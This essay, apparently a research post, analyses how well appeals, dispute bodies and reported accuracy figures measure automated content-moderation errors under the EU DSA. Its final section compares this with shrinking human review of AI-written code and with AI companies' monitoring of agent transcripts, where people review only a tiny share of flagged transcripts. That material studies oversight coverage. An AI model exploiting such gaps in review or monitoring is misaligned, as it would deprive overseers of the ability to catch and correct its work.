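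Successful appeals give only a minimum count of errors, because decisions that nobody appealed may also have been wrong. If *a* is the share of decisions appealed, *r* is the share of appeals that succeeded, and *u* is the share of unappealed decisions that were wrong, the full error rate is *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *u*, assuming the platform judged every appeal correctly. TikTok users left about 243 million actions unappealed, so even a small *u* would greatly increase the total number of errors.

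| Share of unappealed actions that were wrong (*u*) | Wrongful actions in total | TikTok's full error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.1m | 2.8% |
| 1% | 9.6m | 3.7% |
| 5% | 19.3m | 7.5% |
| 46.2%, the same as for appeals | 120m | 46.2% |

The first row holds only if every wronged user appealed and won, and the last only if people with bad cases appeal as readily as people with good ones. Neither condition is believable, and appeals data can't narrow the range between the two rows. To narrow it, somebody would have to review a random sample of the unappealed actions.

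### 2.8% or 6.4%?

Even the minimum is uncertain, because the counts of reversals and decisions don't cover the same things. TikTok's 7.1 million reversals equal 2.8% of the 258.7 million actions it reported, but 6.4% of the roughly 112 million items it removed.

The larger denominator includes every kind of restriction, while the smaller one includes only removed content. People can also complain about other restrictions, so dividing all reversals by removals alone probably gives too high a figure. Neither denominator includes decisions to leave a reported post up, although the person who reported it can also complain and, if they succeed, the platform takes the post down.

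The error rate would look much higher if the count of removals left out comments. In the first half of 2025, before it began counting comments, TikTok removed 27.8 million pieces of content in the EU, according to TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025). If it removed as much non-comment content in the second half, and none of the reversals involved comments, it would have reversed 26% of those removals.

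TikTok's worldwide figures make it very unlikely that most of the EU's 7.1 million reversals restored removed videos. The 27.8 million videos removed in the EU were about 7% of the 380 million that TikTok removed worldwide in the second half of 2025. TikTok reinstated 8.4 million videos worldwide in the last quarter. If it reinstated about as many in the quarter before, the half-year total was near 17 million. The EU's 7.1 million reversals would be more than 40% of that total, compared with the EU's 7% share of removals. Most of the reversals must therefore concern something else, such as comments, accounts or restrictions short of removal.

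TikTok's first two DSA reports show how much the choice of denominator can affect an error rate. Its *DSA Transparency report September 2023* (2023) used reinstatements after appeal to measure the error rate of its automated moderation, which it put at about 6%. Its *DSA Transparency Report October to December 2023* gave a rate of 1.4%, which the company said took in "a broader range of automated enforcement actions".

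A fall of that size could have happened without a better classifier. In September 2023, TikTok received 472,254 appeals and reinstated 267,140 videos, adverts or livestreaming rights. That month it removed about 4.0 million videos, livestreams and adverts, and restricted another 14 million items without removing them.

| September 2023 | Actions | Reinstatements as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Removals only | 4.0m | 6.6% |
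| Removals and restrictions | 18.2m | 1.5% |

Both rows use the same month and the same reinstatements, yet the two results are close to the error rates in TikTok's successive reports. They don't reproduce those rates exactly, because TikTok's rates cover only automated decisions and its second rate is for a later period. But adding millions of mild restrictions, which users may not notice or think worth contesting, is enough to cut an error rate by three quarters.

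TikTok warned in its first report that reinstatements in a period can't be compared directly with actions in the same period, since some appeals concern earlier decisions. This mismatch matters less over half a year than over a month.

### TikTok's steady rate as people withdrew

In April 2026, TikTok responded to an article about abusive mass reporting by citing its appeals record as evidence of accuracy. It said that "fewer than 5% of the videos we removed were restored globally" in the last quarter of 2025 (TikTok, 2026).

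The rate barely changed in the following quarter, even though removals not credited to automation fell by almost 75%. The table uses TikTok's worldwide figures for late 2025 and early 2026, as IT-Online reported them.

| | Oct–Dec 2025 | Jan–Mar 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 175.3m | 184.0m |
| Share not credited to automation | 13% | 3% |
| Videos reinstated | 8.36m | 8.84m |
| Reinstated as a share of removals | 4.8% | 4.8% |

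This is mild evidence in TikTok's favour. About a tenth of removals became automated. If TikTok had reinstated 20% of those instead of around 5%, and nothing else had changed, its overall reinstatement rate would have risen to about 6.3%. So a large drop in accuracy on these removals should have been visible, provided that users appealed as often as before and TikTok judged their appeals as strictly.

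Nobody outside TikTok can check either condition. In the invented example below, the software makes twice as many mistakes in the second quarter, but the reinstatement rate stays the same because users have become less likely to appeal.

| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrongful removals | 80 | 160 |
| Wronged users who appeal | 60 | 60 |
| Videos reinstated | 48 | 48 |
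| Reinstatement rate | 4.8% | 4.8% |

Users might not appeal because they expect another machine to reject them, or because TikTok has made the appeal button harder to find. The rate would also stay level if TikTok became stricter on appeal while its first decisions got worse. We would also expect a steady rate if the company only changed which removals it credits to automation, as its EU figures give some reason to suspect, because the decisions themselves would not have changed.

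In early 2026, TikTok reinstated 8.8 million videos but credited only 6.0 million removals to anything other than automation. Even if it had reversed all 6.0 million, the other 2.8 million reinstated videos would have been automated removals. TikTok therefore reversed between 1.6% and 5.0% of its automated removals. The lower limit assumes that TikTok removed most of the reinstated videos in the same quarter it reinstated them, which is plausible because it decided the typical EU appeal in under ten hours in 2023. This method gives no lower limit for the last quarter of 2025, because removals not credited to automation outnumbered reinstatements.

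### Who appeals, and who answers

People appeal when they think they can win and when winning is worth the effort. Someone who earns a living from an account will appeal its suspension, but hardly anyone will appeal the removal of a two-word comment. Appealed decisions are therefore likely to be wrong more often than the rest.

Many people with good cases also don't appeal. Some don't know they can, and others can't tell what they supposedly did wrong. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte made the same complaint about TikTok's explanations as about Facebook's, and added that users who ask for more detail often get none or wait a long time for it. A platform that explains its decisions badly could therefore have fewer known errors, because fewer users would appeal.

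Reinstatement rates also differ between countries. TikTok restored 2.4% of the videos it removed in Lebanon in late 2025, based on figures in Arab News' *TikTok reinforces commitment to a safer digital space in MENA*. In Nepal it restored 3.2% in early 2026, according to B360's *TikTok releases Q1 2026 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* (2026). Both are well below the worldwide 4.8%. These low rates could mean that the software makes fewer mistakes in Lebanon and Nepal, that users there appeal less often, or that reviewers are worse at spotting mistakes in local languages.

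The meaning of a reversal also depends on who decides the appeal. The DSA requires qualified staff to supervise these decisions but allows software to do most of the work. In 2023 TikTok wrote only that appeals "may be sent to moderators". If a classifier wrongly removes a satirical video and a similar classifier reviews the appeal, the second may well repeat the mistake, and the platform will then record the removal as correct. A platform could also use software to grant appeals generously and save reviewers' time, in which case the reversal rate would exaggerate how often the original decisions were wrong.

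Given its caseload, TikTok probably relies heavily on software to handle appeals. If a tenth of its 3,738 EU moderators reviewed only complaints, for six hours a day over 110 working days, they could spend just under a minute on each of the 15.4 million complaints.

### Posts that stayed up

Authors appeal only when a platform acts against them, so even a perfect appeals system for authors would miss harmful posts wrongly left online. When software scores such a post too low to send it to a human reviewer, the mistake comes to light only if another user reports the post and then contests the platform's refusal to act.

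Few people appeal successfully. *Appeals by Reporters*, from Tumblr's owner Automattic, lists 153 appeals from people who had reported content to the company. Automattic granted one and rejected eight, and the other 144 didn't contest a decision on an earlier report.

The best outside evidence on posts left up comes from Appeals Centre Europe, a certified out-of-court dispute body. It covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and is free for users. Its staff ask the platform for the disputed content and judge whether the platform followed its own rules. The table draws on the centre's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers April 2025 to March 2026. In a default decision, the user wins because the platform didn't send the content.

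| What the user disputed | Decisions after seeing the content | Overturned | Default decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The platform removed a post | about 590 | 52% | about 1,200 |
| The platform left a post up | about 2,160 | 63% | about 1,100 |
| The platform suspended an account | under 150 | 35% | about 5,000 |

When the centre saw the content, it overturned 59% of the platforms' decisions overall. It overturned decisions to leave posts up more often than decisions to remove them, and internal appeals mostly miss posts that were wrongly left up.

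The results also vary widely by subject and platform. The centre disagreed with 70% of decisions to leave up posts reported as hate speech and 75% for violence and crime, but only 31% for misinformation. Among decisions to remove posts, it disagreed most often with those on restricted goods and services, at 65%. For posts reported as hate speech, it overturned 83% of TikTok's decisions, 74% of Instagram's, 61% of Facebook's and 58% of YouTube's.

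None of these percentages estimates how often platforms are wrong. Campaign groups submitted many of the disputes about posts left up, and they choose posts they believe break the rules. Three such groups account for more than 1,000 of the reviewed cases, and the centre sided with them 68% of the time. Another organisation submitted hundreds of racist Instagram posts connected with one football match. The centre had reviewed 20 of them and overturned Meta every time.

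The centre also doesn't report whether software or a person made the original decision. The most suggestive evidence comes from Slovakia, where the civic association digiQ submitted posts attacking Roma, migrants and other groups. The centre overturned the platforms' decisions in 84% of the digiQ cases it could review. It describes the vast majority of these posts as Slovak hate speech that automated filters had missed or that the platforms hadn't assessed. The rate was 64% for cases from NEVER AGAIN, a Polish association. The difference could reflect weaker moderation in a smaller language, but the two groups may have chosen different kinds of post.

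Winning also changes little for many complainants, because the decisions aren't binding. The centre had sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on the three groups' cases but knew of only a handful that they had carried out.

### Losing by not answering

Platforms lost 6,641 of the 7,770 cases (85.5%) that all the dispute bodies decided in the second half of 2025, according to Maynard. Maynard offers two possible reasons, that stronger cases go to outside bodies and that platforms are too lenient with themselves in their own complaint systems, but says the data can't settle which is right. Default decisions are a third possible reason, and they could account for much of the figure.

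Of the Appeals Centre's 10,285 decisions, 7,378 (72%) were defaults. Counting them as losses raises the platforms' loss rate from 59% to 88%, although nobody at the centre judged the content in those cases.

If *d* is the share of default decisions and *w* is the share of reviewed cases that the platform loses, the platform's overall loss rate is *d* + (1 − *d*) × *w*. The table shows how large *d* would have to be to produce an overall loss rate of 85.5%.

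| Platform loses this share of reviewed cases | Default share that gives 85.5% overall |
|---|---|
| 50% | 71% |
| 59% | 65% |
| 72% | 48% |

If the other bodies had as many defaults as the Appeals Centre, and platforms reported every default as a loss, the platforms would have lost only about half of the cases that anyone examined. Both assumptions are uncertain, but defaults are common elsewhere too. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that User Rights, a German dispute body, found against the platform in 84.4% of the cases it concluded in 2025, but in 72.1% of those it examined on their legal merits. In disputes over restricted content where the platform should have supplied the material, User Rights made 66% of its decisions without the necessary information, and nearly all of those favored the user. Eder and Russo work for User Rights and have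 an interest in making outside review look valuable, but these figures make its headline result look less impressive.

The timing also points to defaults. In the first half of 2025, dispute bodies overturned 52% of closed cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, according to the European Commission. In June 2025 the Appeals Centre began accepting disputes over suspended accounts. These soon became its most common type of dispute and the one where platforms most often sent nothing. A rise from 52% to 85.5% within half a year fits a surge in defaults much better than a sudden, sharp drop in moderation quality.

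The share of cases a platform loses can depend on which cases are counted. TikTok (2025) reports that dispute bodies closed 59 TikTok cases in the second half of 2024. They disagreed with the company in 17, agreed with it in 13 and closed the other 29 without a formal decision. TikTok therefore lost 57% of the formal decisions but only 29% of all closed cases.

But a missing file isn't evidence that the platform was right. Platforms might hold back the cases they expect to lose, though they also have more innocent reasons. YouTube, which had sent the Appeals Centre nothing by August 2025, said the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to share users' data, according to *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* (2025). The two have since signed a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube has started sending content. Eder and colleagues add that some platforms struggle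 to trace their own decisions from start to finish, which makes the records hard to find.

These gaps are worst for account suspensions. The centre received more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts, and Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100. Platforms sometimes said they couldn't find the post behind a suspension, or sent the text of the user's profile instead. The centre's 35% overturn rate for suspensions is therefore based on the few cases where a platform could find the evidence and was willing to share it. If platforms keep better records when a person has reviewed an account, suspensions that software imposed alone are the most likely to be missing from those cases.

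## What do error rates reveal about decisions no one checked?

Appeals can't show how often software is wrong when nobody complains. But since the second half of 2025, the EU's common template has required the largest platforms to report the accuracy, precision and recall of their automated moderation. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were right, including decisions to leave a post up. Trujillo and colleagues collected these figures from the reports of the eight largest social media platforms.

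| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 |
| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 |
| YouTube, user content | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 |
| YouTube, adverts | 0.977 | 0.963 | 0.9996 |

The platforms seem to have measured different things, and a high recall here is not good evidence that a platform misses little. Most of these figures look excellent, except those for Facebook, whose software caught about half of the rule-breaking content, and YouTube, whose software caught hardly any of it outside adverts.

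### How near-perfect accuracy can hide missed harm

Suppose users publish 1,000,000 posts, 50 of which break the rules. Software removes 26 of the 50, misses the other 24, and removes one post that follows the rules.

- Accuracy is 999,975 out of 1,000,000, which rounds to 1.0000.
- Precision is 26 out of 27, or 0.96.
- Recall is 26 out of 50, or 0.52.

These match Facebook's three figures, although the software missed nearly half of the harmful posts. Software that never removed anything would still be correct on 99.995% of the posts. When almost all posts are harmless, accuracy mostly measures how often the software correctly leaves posts up.

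The example uses invented numbers, and violations on Facebook are probably more common than 50 in a million. Facebook may have rounded its accuracy to 1.00, since its other two figures have only two decimal places. If so, up to one decision in 200 could have been wrong.

### What did the platforms test their software on?

If a platform measured accuracy (*A*), precision (*p*) and recall (*r*) on the same items, the share of those items that broke the rules must be

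(1 − *A*) ÷ [*r*(1/*p* − 1) + (1 − *r*)].

The numerator is the overall error rate. The denominator is the number of wrongful removals and misses per rule-breaking item. For TikTok, this gives 0.082 ÷ 0.085, or about 96%.

| Platform | Share of tested items that broke the rules |
|---|---|
| Facebook | about 1% or less |
| YouTube, user content | about 1% |
| Instagram | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | about 7% |
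| YouTube, adverts | about 59% |
| Pinterest | about 74% |
| X | about 75% |
| TikTok | about 96% |
| Snapchat | no possible value |

Facebook, Instagram and YouTube apparently tested their software on roughly the ordinary mix of posts. TikTok's figures are consistent with a test made up almost entirely of violations, presumably ones it had already found. A harmful post that nobody noticed would not be in such a test, so it couldn't lower the measured recall.

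TikTok's own description supports this reading. Its recall of 0.938 equals the share of violating content that its software handled without human review, according to Social Media Today. TikTok therefore seems to have counted only known violations. If so, its "recall" measures how the company divides work between software and people, and TikTok could raise it to 100% by dismissing its reviewers, without catching any more violating videos.

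YouTube's recall of 0.0015 is hard to take literally. YouTube reported 30 million actions on user content in the EU. If software made all of them and 86% were right, that recall would imply about 17 billion rule-breaking items in six months. If those items were 1% of everything tested, the total would be around 1.6 trillion, or more than 3,000 for each of YouTube's 479 million EU users. Users don't post that many videos and comments, but about 18 views per user per day is believable, so YouTube may have counted views somewhere in the calculation. YouTube also supplied ranges where the template asks for averages, which makes the figure less certain.

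Snapchat reported a precision of 0.94, a recall of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.84. These figures can't all describe the same test, because with that precision and recall, accuracy can't fall below about 0.89. Snapchat must have used different items for different measures or a nonstandard definition for one of them.

All these measures also depend on who decided which items really broke the rules. Meta audits random samples of its decisions, but the indicator it published for the first half of 2025 was the share of automated actions that it later reversed, which it calls the automation overturn rate. This rate was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined. Like other reversal rates, it is a poor measure of error, and Meta called it "directionally approximate".

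TikTok said that 97.6% of its automated decisions were "confirmed as correct". The phrase does not specify whether reviewers, another model or the lack of a successful appeal confirmed them. In the previous half-year, TikTok had claimed 99.2% accuracy. A fall to 91.8% within six months would be alarming if both figures measured the same thing, but a change of definition is much more likely.

### Does TikTok's precision fit its reinstatements?

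A precision of 97.6% means that 2.4% of automated removals were wrong. Worldwide, TikTok reinstated 4.6% of the videos it removed in the same half-year (17.3 million of 379.8 million), according to the quarterly figures in Lanka Business Online and Business Cafe. The true gap could be larger, because reinstatements leave out mistakes that nobody appealed. Several differences in scope could explain it:

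- The 97.6% covers the EU, while the reinstatements are worldwide.
- The EU report covers livestreams, adverts, shop listings and comments as well as videos, as Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* notes.
- The 97.6% covers only automated decisions, while some of the reinstated videos had been removed by people.
- Some of the videos reinstated in those months came down earlier.
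- TikTok may have reinstated some videos that did break its rules, for instance after changing a rule.

Comments could account for the whole gap. TikTok's EU removals rose from 27.8 million in the first half of 2025 to about 112 million in the second. If comments made up that entire increase and 4.6% of the other removals were wrong, an error rate of 1.7% for comments would bring the average down to 2.4%. That rate is plausible because many comments are obvious spam, but it would mean that the 97.6% figure overstates accuracy for videos.

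Meta's figures have a similar gap. It reported worldwide precision of more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, compared with 96% and 97% in its EU reports for the second half of the year. The worldwide figures include removals by people as well as by software. Meta's software may also work better in European languages than in others, but nobody outside the company can tell how much each difference contributes to the gap.

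### Checking a random sample

A platform can have people judge a random sample of decisions instead of relying on appeals. Suppose 1% of the software's removals are mistakes. The chance that a sample of *n* removals contains no mistake is 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5% at 299 removals. The platform needs a larger sample to measure the error rate than to find a single mistake. For a margin of 0.2 percentage points with 95% confidence, the usual formula gives 1.96² × 0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 0.002², or about 9,500 removals.

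| Aim, if the true error rate is 1% | Removals to check |
|---|---|
| A 95% chance of finding at least one mistake | 299 |
| An estimate within 0.5 percentage points | about 1,500 |
| An estimate within 0.2 percentage points | about 9,500 |

These sample sizes hardly depend on the total number of removals. TikTok's software removed 183.3 million videos in the spring of 2026, and a sample of 9,500 would be about one in 19,000 of them. Two or three full-time reviewers, spending five minutes on each video, could check the sample within the quarter. A platform can therefore know its average error rate well even when humans make a very small share of its decisions.

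An average error rate is a poor guide to errors on rare kinds of content. Facebook's software made 19.3 million content removals in the EU in the first half of 2025, of which only 11,468 were for violent and graphic content. A random sample of 9,500 removals would include about six of that kind. Even if one in five of those removals were wrong, there would be a 26% chance of finding no mistakes among the six.

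The remedy is to sample each combination of violation type and language separately. Facebook lists 14 main types of violation and the EU has 24 official languages, which makes 336 combinations. Checking 299 removals in each would take about 100,000 judgements, or half a year's work for 13 full-time reviewers. Meta could easily afford this. Finding people who can judge a hate speech removal in Maltese may be harder, and some combinations would have fewer than 299 removals in total.

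Measuring recall takes far more work. In the example of a million posts, the software missed 24. A random sample of 9,500 of the posts that stayed up would most likely include none of them, and reviewers would have to read about 4.2 million posts to find 100 misses. A platform can reduce the work by checking more of the posts that its classifier rates as likely violations and fewer of the rest. But violations that the classifier confidently rates as harmless are then the least likely to be sampled.

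Meta and YouTube sample views to estimate the share that go to rule-breaking content. Meta calls this share prevalence, and YouTube calls it the violative view rate. YouTube's first published estimate, for the end of 2020, was 0.16% to 0.18%, or 16 to 18 views in every 10,000. Meta estimated that 0.20% to 0.21% of Facebook views in the second quarter of 2026 were of violent and graphic content.

Sampling views gives more weight to posts that many people saw, so it measures users' exposure to harm well. It doesn't reveal wrongful removals, since nobody can view a deleted post. The resulting rate also depends on what users post as well as on failures by software and people. Violent content stood at 0.15–0.16% at the end of 2025, and Meta attributed its latest rise from that level to events in the world.

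Samples must also be checked often enough to catch brief failures. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) discloses that a bug more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for "a very brief period" in late 2025. If precision is normally 90% and wrongful removals double for one week, precision falls to 82% that week, but the quarterly average falls only to 89.3%. Someone who checked the sample once a quarter would probably dismiss the change as noise.

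### When a model grades the sample

In the same March 2026 update, Meta said it was using AI to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. It didn't explain how it checks the AI's labels. The danger is that the software enforcing the rules and the software measuring the result might make the same mistakes.

Suppose a platform samples 10,000 automated removals, of which 500 were wrong. Reviewers who judged them perfectly would find all 500 and report a precision of 95%. A language model that shares 80% of the enforcement software's misjudgements would find only 100 and report 99%. Enlarging the sample wouldn't help, because the model would still miss about 80% of the wrong removals.

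People can correct for this by rechecking a random 1,000 of the 10,000 removals. They should find about 40 mistakes that the model overlooked. Adding that 4% to the model's 1% gives an estimated error rate of 5%, with a margin of about 1.2 percentage points. So using a model to label the sample is defensible as long as people keep grading some of the same items and the platform publishes how often their labels differ from the model's.

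Human labels aren't a fixed standard either. On Instagram, the measured prevalence of adult nudity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, and Meta attributed the apparent increase to better reviewer training and changes in how reviewers worked. If retraining people can raise the result by about half, replacing them with a model could change it just as much in either direction. Having reviewers and the model label the same sample for a few months would help distinguish changes in measurement from changes on the platform.

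Between the end of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, the prevalence of adult nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta credited language models that closed gaps in enforcement. The new figures were also the first due to include AI measurement, so users may have seen less nudity, or the new labeller may have recognised less of it. The same report showed a rise in violent content, which is mild evidence that the new method doesn't make every figure look better.

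Old human decisions are a poor test for a model that learned from them. If reviewers misread a dialect, a model trained on their decisions will tend to repeat their mistakes, and a test against those decisions will count the shared mistakes as correct, so the score measures how well the model imitates the reviewers. Meta's claim that its models make 13% fewer mistakes than people therefore depends on whether somebody judged the test posts again without relying on the old decisions. Meta says it compares models with its most experienced reviewers before deployment, which is better than using old labels, provided those reviewers don't see the model's answer first.

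### Which languages and topics do worse?

Only Facebook and Instagram gave accuracy figures for all 24 official EU languages. X gave them for seven, the same number of EU languages its moderation team covered in 2024. That may be a coincidence, but a platform needs people who can read a language to check its software's decisions in that language. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube gave figures by country, which can hide poor accuracy in one language. If software handles French well and Arabic badly, a figure for France averages the two.

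Meta's overturn rates for the first half of 2025 are the most detailed evidence by language. They cover automated actions on users' posts on Facebook, and these are some of the 24:

| Language | Automated actions later overturned |
|---|---|
| Maltese | 24.7% |
| Italian | 23.1% |
| Spanish | 20.6% |
| German | 18.5% |
| French | 15.7% |
| English | 10.7% |
| Polish | 9.7% |
| Estonian | 6.4% |
| Slovenian | 5.9% |

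Maltese has the highest rate and Slovenian the lowest, but Italian and Spanish, which have far more speakers, are near the top, so the rates don't show that small languages do worst. As with TikTok's reinstatement rates in Lebanon and Nepal, a low rate doesn't necessarily mean the software makes fewer mistakes. Meta didn't publish the number of posts for each language, so the Maltese figure might reflect only a few cases.

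All 24 rates are above Meta's overall 4.1%, so the overall figure must cover many actions outside this table. These probably include some of the 105 million Facebook account shutdowns that software carried out in the EU in those six months. For a person whose Italian post was removed, 4.1% is a badly misleading estimate of the risk of error.

Mistakes also vary by topic. On Facebook in the same period, posts restored after appeals amounted to 13% of removals for fraud and deception, 8% for adult nudity and 1% for spam. These figures include removals that people made, but they show how a large volume of spam can lower the average error rate even if the rate for fraud stays the same.

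According to press reports of documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked from Meta, the company's algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time, a figure York and McSherry cite at the start of their article on automated moderation. This presumably means that 77% of the algorithms' deletions of Arabic content were mistakes, a precision of 23%, since deleting 77% of all nonviolent Arabic posts would have left little Arabic on Facebook. The figure is years old and covers one kind of classifier, so it isn't an estimate for today's systems. But Meta could have the same problem today without it appearing in any of the 24 figures the template requires, because Arabic isn't an official EU language.

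### HateAid's test of 301 posts

HateAid, a German organisation that advises people targeted by online abuse, tested five platforms between April 2024 and July 2025. It reported 301 posts that its lawyers considered very likely illegal, such as incitement to hatred, banned symbols and insults. Two people checked each assessment. When a platform refused to remove a post, HateAid filed an internal complaint with the platform, and it took 50 cases to out-of-court dispute bodies.

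According to HateAid's *Recht ohne Reichweite*, platforms removed 44% of the posts after a simple notice in 2024 and 47% in 2025. After every available remedy, 57% had come down. The success rate of internal complaints dropped from 24% to 7.2%.

| Platform | Removed after notice or complaint, 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 78% | 44% |
| Instagram | 52% | 40% |
| YouTube | 38% | 28% |
| TikTok | 33% | 46% |
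| X | about 74% | about 74% |

HateAid doesn't claim that its sample is representative. If it divided the posts evenly, it had only about 30 per platform each year, and a result near 50% would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Chance could easily explain TikTok's improvement, but it is a less likely explanation for Facebook's fall of 34 points. That fall coincided with Meta's decision in January 2025 to allow more speech under its own rules, although, as HateAid points out, the decision shouldn't have changed how Meta treats illegal posts.

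All 301 posts were online when HateAid found them, so the test leaves out everything that software had already removed and can't be used to estimate recall. But it does show what kind of post gets through. HateAid found that platforms often left up "algospeak", coded spellings and symbols that people understand easily but software may not.

The results don't show that people judged these posts better than software did. Meta says that people review all such notices, and HateAid considers this believable because Facebook decided only 14% of them within an hour. X decided 70% within an hour, and HateAid suspects that X and TikTok automate many of these decisions without telling users. If so, X's software removed more of the illegal posts than Facebook's reviewers did in 2025. But HateAid reported only posts that it considered illegal, so a system that deleted everything users reported would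 have scored 100%. HateAid would also have had to report some harmless posts to test whether X's software could distinguish them from illegal ones.

YouTube removed the smallest share over the whole period, 32%. Software alone processed 30% of the notices about illegal content on YouTube in the first half of 2025 (221,631 of 741,820), according to Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025). More than half of all notices concerned copyright, where automated matching works well, so people may still have judged most of the hate speech that YouTube left up.

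## Is this a sound guide to losing oversight of AI work?

The number of posts on the large platforms grew faster than the number of reviewers, so software took over most decisions, and people continued to review doubtful cases, complaints and some samples. AI systems now write most of the new code at the leading AI companies and do a growing part of their research. If those companies follow the same path, people will check a shrinking share of that work before anyone uses it, and nobody will know how often the rest is wrong.

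Several people with experience of moderation have applied its lessons to AI, but none appears to have compared how much people still review in the two fields. In *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, Vykhrest (2025) draws on work at TikTok to argue that AI companies should build in safety from the start and publish their failed safety tests. In *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations*, Oversight Board members Carozza and Nossel (2025) want chatbot users to be able to object to an answer and to reach a person in cases of severe harm. Yoshino, another Board member, wants independent overseers who apply external standards and explain their decisions. Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino (2026) test that proposal against the Board's own experience in a podcast. A former member of Meta's generative AI team writes in *Speed-Running Content Moderation* that the job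 felt like repeating fifteen years of moderation decisions at speed.

These authors mostly discuss rules, products and institutions. Nobody seems to have published a rebuttal of the narrower comparison, so it has to be tested against what is known about AI work.

### Code review at one company and in open source

Among kinds of AI work, code has the best data because developers record their reviews. A developer normally submits a change as a pull request, which colleagues can read, comment on and approve before someone merges it into the shared code.

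*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 figure of 21.2, and the company labelled about 90% of all pull requests as AI-authored. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold.

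The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The table applies the reported shares to every 100 pull requests in early 2025. The results are approximate because the starting shares may describe slightly different months.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed by a person who left a comment | 39 | 65 |
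| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |
| Reviewed by AI | 19 | 260 |

People therefore reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, even though their share fell. At TikTok, the number of removals made by people fell by 90% after 2023. The software company looks more like TikTok between 2021 and 2022, when automation handled the growth in removals and people made about as many as before. There is no evidence in the data that the company will later reduce the number of human reviews.

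The share of reviews with comments also fell. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many without comment. The record doesn't show whether a silent approval followed half an hour of reading or took a single click.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But a revert rate, like a reversal rate on appeal, counts only the mistakes that somebody noticed, and fewer people can notice them when fewer read the code. The study can't rule out slower damage, such as code that is harder to maintain.

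Open-source projects, whose code and reviews are public, show a smaller change in how often people review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined AI-related projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use, the same as in early 2024. The rate for those with AI use was typically eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the data were weighted by contributor. Accounts that submit pull requests in bulk were the exception. Their review rate fell from about 50% to under 30%, or to about 40% in projects that were active throughout.

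Comments per line of code fell much further, to 36% of the early 2024 level for pull requests with AI use and 46% for the rest. Over the same period, the typical regular contributor submitted 183% more code. If reviewers had written the same number of comments on 2.83 times as much code, comments per line would have fallen to 35%. So reviewers may be paying as much attention as before but spreading it over far more code. The human share of moderation decisions on platforms began to fall in the same way.

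Other measurements look worse but are harder to interpret. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular repositories, and AI agents had written 72% of the review comments. The paper warns that maintainers may read a change without leaving a trace. Osmani, in *Agentic Code Review*, cites figures from Faros AI, a company that tracked 22,000 developers. As their teams adopted AI, pull requests merged without review rose by 31.3% and incidents per pull request more than tripled. The rise in incidents conflicts with the stable quality that He and colleagues found. The 31.3% is also ambiguous, because it may refer to the number of unreviewed merges rather than their share. If it does, and total merges grew by more than 31.3%, the unreviewed share fell.

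### How much do AI companies' own staff read?

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026. That figure doesn't show how much of the code a person read. Bodkin and colleagues quote Anthropic's prediction in the same report that human review will become the bottleneck if people can't keep up with Claude. They also quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Selsam was describing only his own habits, and neither company appears to publish the share of its code changes that a person reviewed.

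The closest published figures are about monitoring, in which software scans transcripts of AI agents' work and flags suspicious ones. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of them. One or two in every thousand transcripts are flagged, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. People therefore review one in 2,000 flagged transcripts and at most about one in a million overall. At OpenAI, between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of the agents' internal coding sessions went to further review. The paper infers these shares from what the companies chose to report.

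The one-in-a-million figure covers only monitoring, so it isn't the human share of AI work at Anthropic. It leaves out the employee who gave an agent its task and may have read the result carefully. The human share on a platform similarly depends on whether one counts uploads or removals.

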